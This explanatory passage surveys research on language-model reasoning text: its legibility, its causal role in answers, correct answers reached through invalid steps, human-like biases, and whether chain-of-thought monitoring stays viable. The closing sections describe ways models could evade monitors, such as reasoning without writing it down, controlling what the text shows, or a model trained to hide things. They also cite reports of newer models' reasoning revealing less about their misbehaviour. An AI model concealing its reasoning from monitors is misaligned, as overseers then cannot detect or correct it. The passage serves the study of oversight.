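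Researchers also disagree about whether strange text helps a model reason. A forum discussion, *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, includes a phrase from OpenAI's o3: "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". One participant doubts that this is efficient shorthand, since there would be little reason to repeat a word, and thinks o3's writing drifted because nothing rewarded it for sounding human. Another compares such text to private notes that only their writer can follow. Making a model write plainly could reduce its accuracy if the odd words are shorthand, but not if they are drift.

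Readability also depends on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* treats reasoning as legible if weaker models can use it, a definition that suits systems where a cheap model monitors an expensive one. But a language model may be able to follow text that a person can't, so neither this kind of test nor the model-only ratings of Ring-Zero's reasoning can show that the text is readable to people.

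### Whether the reasoning leads to the answer

Readable text can still have little to do with how a model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) devised two tests for this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

The first measures *causal importance*. The researchers cut off the reasoning after each token and record the probability, p, that the model would give its eventual answer at that point. They then calculate

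(1/T) · Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where pₖ is the probability after k tokens and p_T is the probability after all T of them. JS stands for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If a model gives its answer a probability of 90% from the start and never wavers, the score is 0, and the reasoning has changed nothing. If the probability is 10% for the first half of the reasoning and 90% for the second half, the score is about 0.18 (using natural logarithms).

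The second test measures *sufficiency*. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, tries to infer the answer from the reasoning with the answer removed, once with the question and once without it. If it gives the same answer both times, the reasoning counts as sufficient. This standard is lenient because a reader can often fill in missing steps.

The team applied reinforcement learning to an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B, using 40 kinds of puzzle and problem. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. On tasks that ended with low scores on both measures, a model trained to answer immediately was on average about 5 points more accurate than one trained to reason first. On tasks with a high score on either measure, the model trained to reason first was 18 points more accurate. The reward apparently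 led the model to write reasoning even where it didn't need any.

The starting model made a lasting difference. Tasks on which it already wrote clear reasoning tended to be the ones with clear reasoning at the end, with a correlation of 0.62 for sufficiency. Yu and colleagues then tried to improve the start on eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini to explain solutions as if teaching a student, and trained the model to imitate the explanations but not the final answers. Reinforcement learning followed, with these approximate results:

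| Seed examples | Causal importance at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without seeds to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Two examples were enough to stop the reasoning from collapsing into vague plans. This is good evidence that a warm start can give a model reasoning that it uses and others can check, and that reinforcement learning can then build on it. But the seeds were model-written, so the experiment doesn't show that human-written explanations would work as well.

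When the researchers added either measure to the reward instead of using seed examples, both measures generally rose and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its reasoning, so the researchers also scored the reasoning with such repetitions removed, and the improvement remained. But these rewards didn't reliably raise accuracy on tasks the model could hardly ever solve, where the seeds had an advantage.

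### Correct answers with invalid steps

A program can't usually check reasoning in ordinary language. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, got around this with artificial school mathematics problems in which a program knows every quantity and how it depends on the others. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on solutions that contained only the necessary steps and no mistakes. The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and the tests went up to 23:

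| Operations needed | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with invalid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 of another organ. To count the organs in a manatee, a solution should add 21 glands to the 18 other organs. If it uses the number of manatees instead of the number of glands, it gets the same total because both are 21. The arithmetic is right, so a reader who doesn't go back to the problem would see nothing wrong.

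On the hardest problems, about half of the invalid solutions that reached correct answers were of this plausible kind, or about 16% of all correct answers at that level. Most of the rest broke the required format. Luck also played a part, because the problems use arithmetic with only 23 possible answers, and a program that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time. These models had learned only from flawless examples, and nothing in their training encouraged concealment. Starting from perfect seed examples therefore doesn't guarantee valid reasoning on harder problems.

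The researchers also deliberately damaged the training examples. When they scrambled the first tenth of the sentences, which contained about a fifth of the text, the model scored 60.1% on the hardest problems, slightly more than with clean examples, although it never wrote a fully valid solution. When they paired each problem with the solution to a different one, the model correctly answered 82% of problems within the range it had trained on, compared with 88% for a model that wrote no reasoning. In the experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues, by contrast, reasoning from the wrong problem had improved performance on mazes. The content of the reasoning seems to matter in calculations where each step depends on the last, even if a model can tolerate some damage to it.

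### Human errors of judgment

Researchers adapt tests from psychology to find human-like biases in models. To test for anchoring, the tendency to rely on the first number one hears, they might ask a model whether a river is longer than 300 km and then ask for its actual length. In other runs, the first question uses 3,000 km instead. If the average estimates are 860 km and 1,400 km, they differ by 540 km, which is 20% of the 2,700 km difference between the anchors. If the anchors had no effect, this figure would be 0%.

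Such a test can detect a bias but not show which stage of training caused it. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) first repeated the same fine-tuning several times, changing only the random numbers, to see how much chance affected more than 30 biases. They then swapped instruction data between models to test whether the biases depended more on the fine-tuning data or the pretrained network. Chance had some effect, but models that shared a pretrained network had more similar biases than models that shared only fine-tuning data.

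Removing human seed examples is therefore unlikely to remove human-like biases, since they mostly originate in the pretrained network, which remains. But the experiment involved instruction tuning, and reinforcement learning could have different effects. It might weaken a bias that leads to wrong answers or strengthen one that earns reward. A direct test would measure the same biases in DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero and a version of V3-Base trained only on R1's seed examples. DeepSeek's published benchmarks for these models don't cover such biases.

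Self-training can also produce such errors by itself, as when STaR made one Qwen model much more overconfident. Models can make human-like mistakes without any human text. Puduppully and colleagues trained their models only on problems and solutions generated by a program, and every training question asked for the last quantity in a chain of calculations. When the researchers asked for an earlier quantity in the same problem, the model sometimes kept calculating towards the last one. Among correct answers to 20-operation problems, the share with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. People make a similar mistake when they answer the question they expected. If a model trained without seeds shows a familiar human error, the error may come from human writing or from practice questions that were too much alike.

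### Whether readable reasoning is worth protecting

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that models that reason in human language give people a valuable chance to notice an intention to misbehave. They accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, but they worry that changes in training could remove this chance and ask developers to consider that risk. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that monitors did better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. If so, it may be worth accepting slightly lower accuracy to get reasoning that people can check.

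Critics reply that the text's human style encourages readers to trust it more than they should. Puduppully and colleagues warn that correct answers and plausible reasoning don't show that the reasoning is sound, especially on unfamiliar problems. In a position paper, team member Subbarao Kambhampati and others also urge researchers to stop anthropomorphizing this text by calling it reasoning or thinking. DeepSeek had a similar worry about the conversational style that R1 learned from its seeds.

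The two sides often have different uses in mind. Someone relying on a proof needs every step to be right, whereas a safety monitor needs only enough clues to raise an alarm, and reasoning with a few invalid steps can still reveal a harmful plan. Puduppully and colleagues accept that monitoring can be useful even when the reasoning is imperfect. The findings on causal importance are a more serious problem for monitors. If a model's action is determined before it writes anything, its text may not show the real reason at all.

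Both starts are exposed to this difficulty, according to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). The researchers studied two abilities that could help a model evade a monitor. One is solving problems without writing any reasoning, and the other is controlling what the reasoning shows. Each stage of development contributed differently:

- Pretraining improved unwritten reasoning, as base models that predict text better could do more without a chain of thought.
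- Some changes to the network's architecture had the same effect.
- Reinforcement learning could increase a model's control over its reasoning text.
- Training on model-generated data could also increase this control.

OpenAI describes the two abilities as imperfect stand-ins for how well a monitor would do, but expects the reasoning of more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. A cold start and a warm start both include pretraining and reinforcement learning. A warm start on model-written seeds adds model-generated data, which may give the model slightly more control over what it reveals. Human-written seeds would avoid that source of control.

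The effect of reinforcement learning is less certain than that of pretraining. An earlier OpenAI study found that models' control over their reasoning fell quickly with more training after pretraining, and with more time to think. For pretraining, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects results from several sources in which models that predicted text better also did more reasoning without writing it down.

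Recent models fit the pessimistic forecast. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's report on its Astra model, which found that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise concludes from tests of unreleased models that several properties monitors depend on are weakening.

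Developers may be able to reverse some of this with further training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage that rewards a model when its reasoning makes its output easier to predict. The stage doesn't use a monitor, so the model gets no practice at fooling one. It helped both in unaltered models and in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor. However, a model could also earn the reward by choosing its answer first and then describing that choice accurately, so the text could warn a monitor about what the model will do and still give a false account of why.
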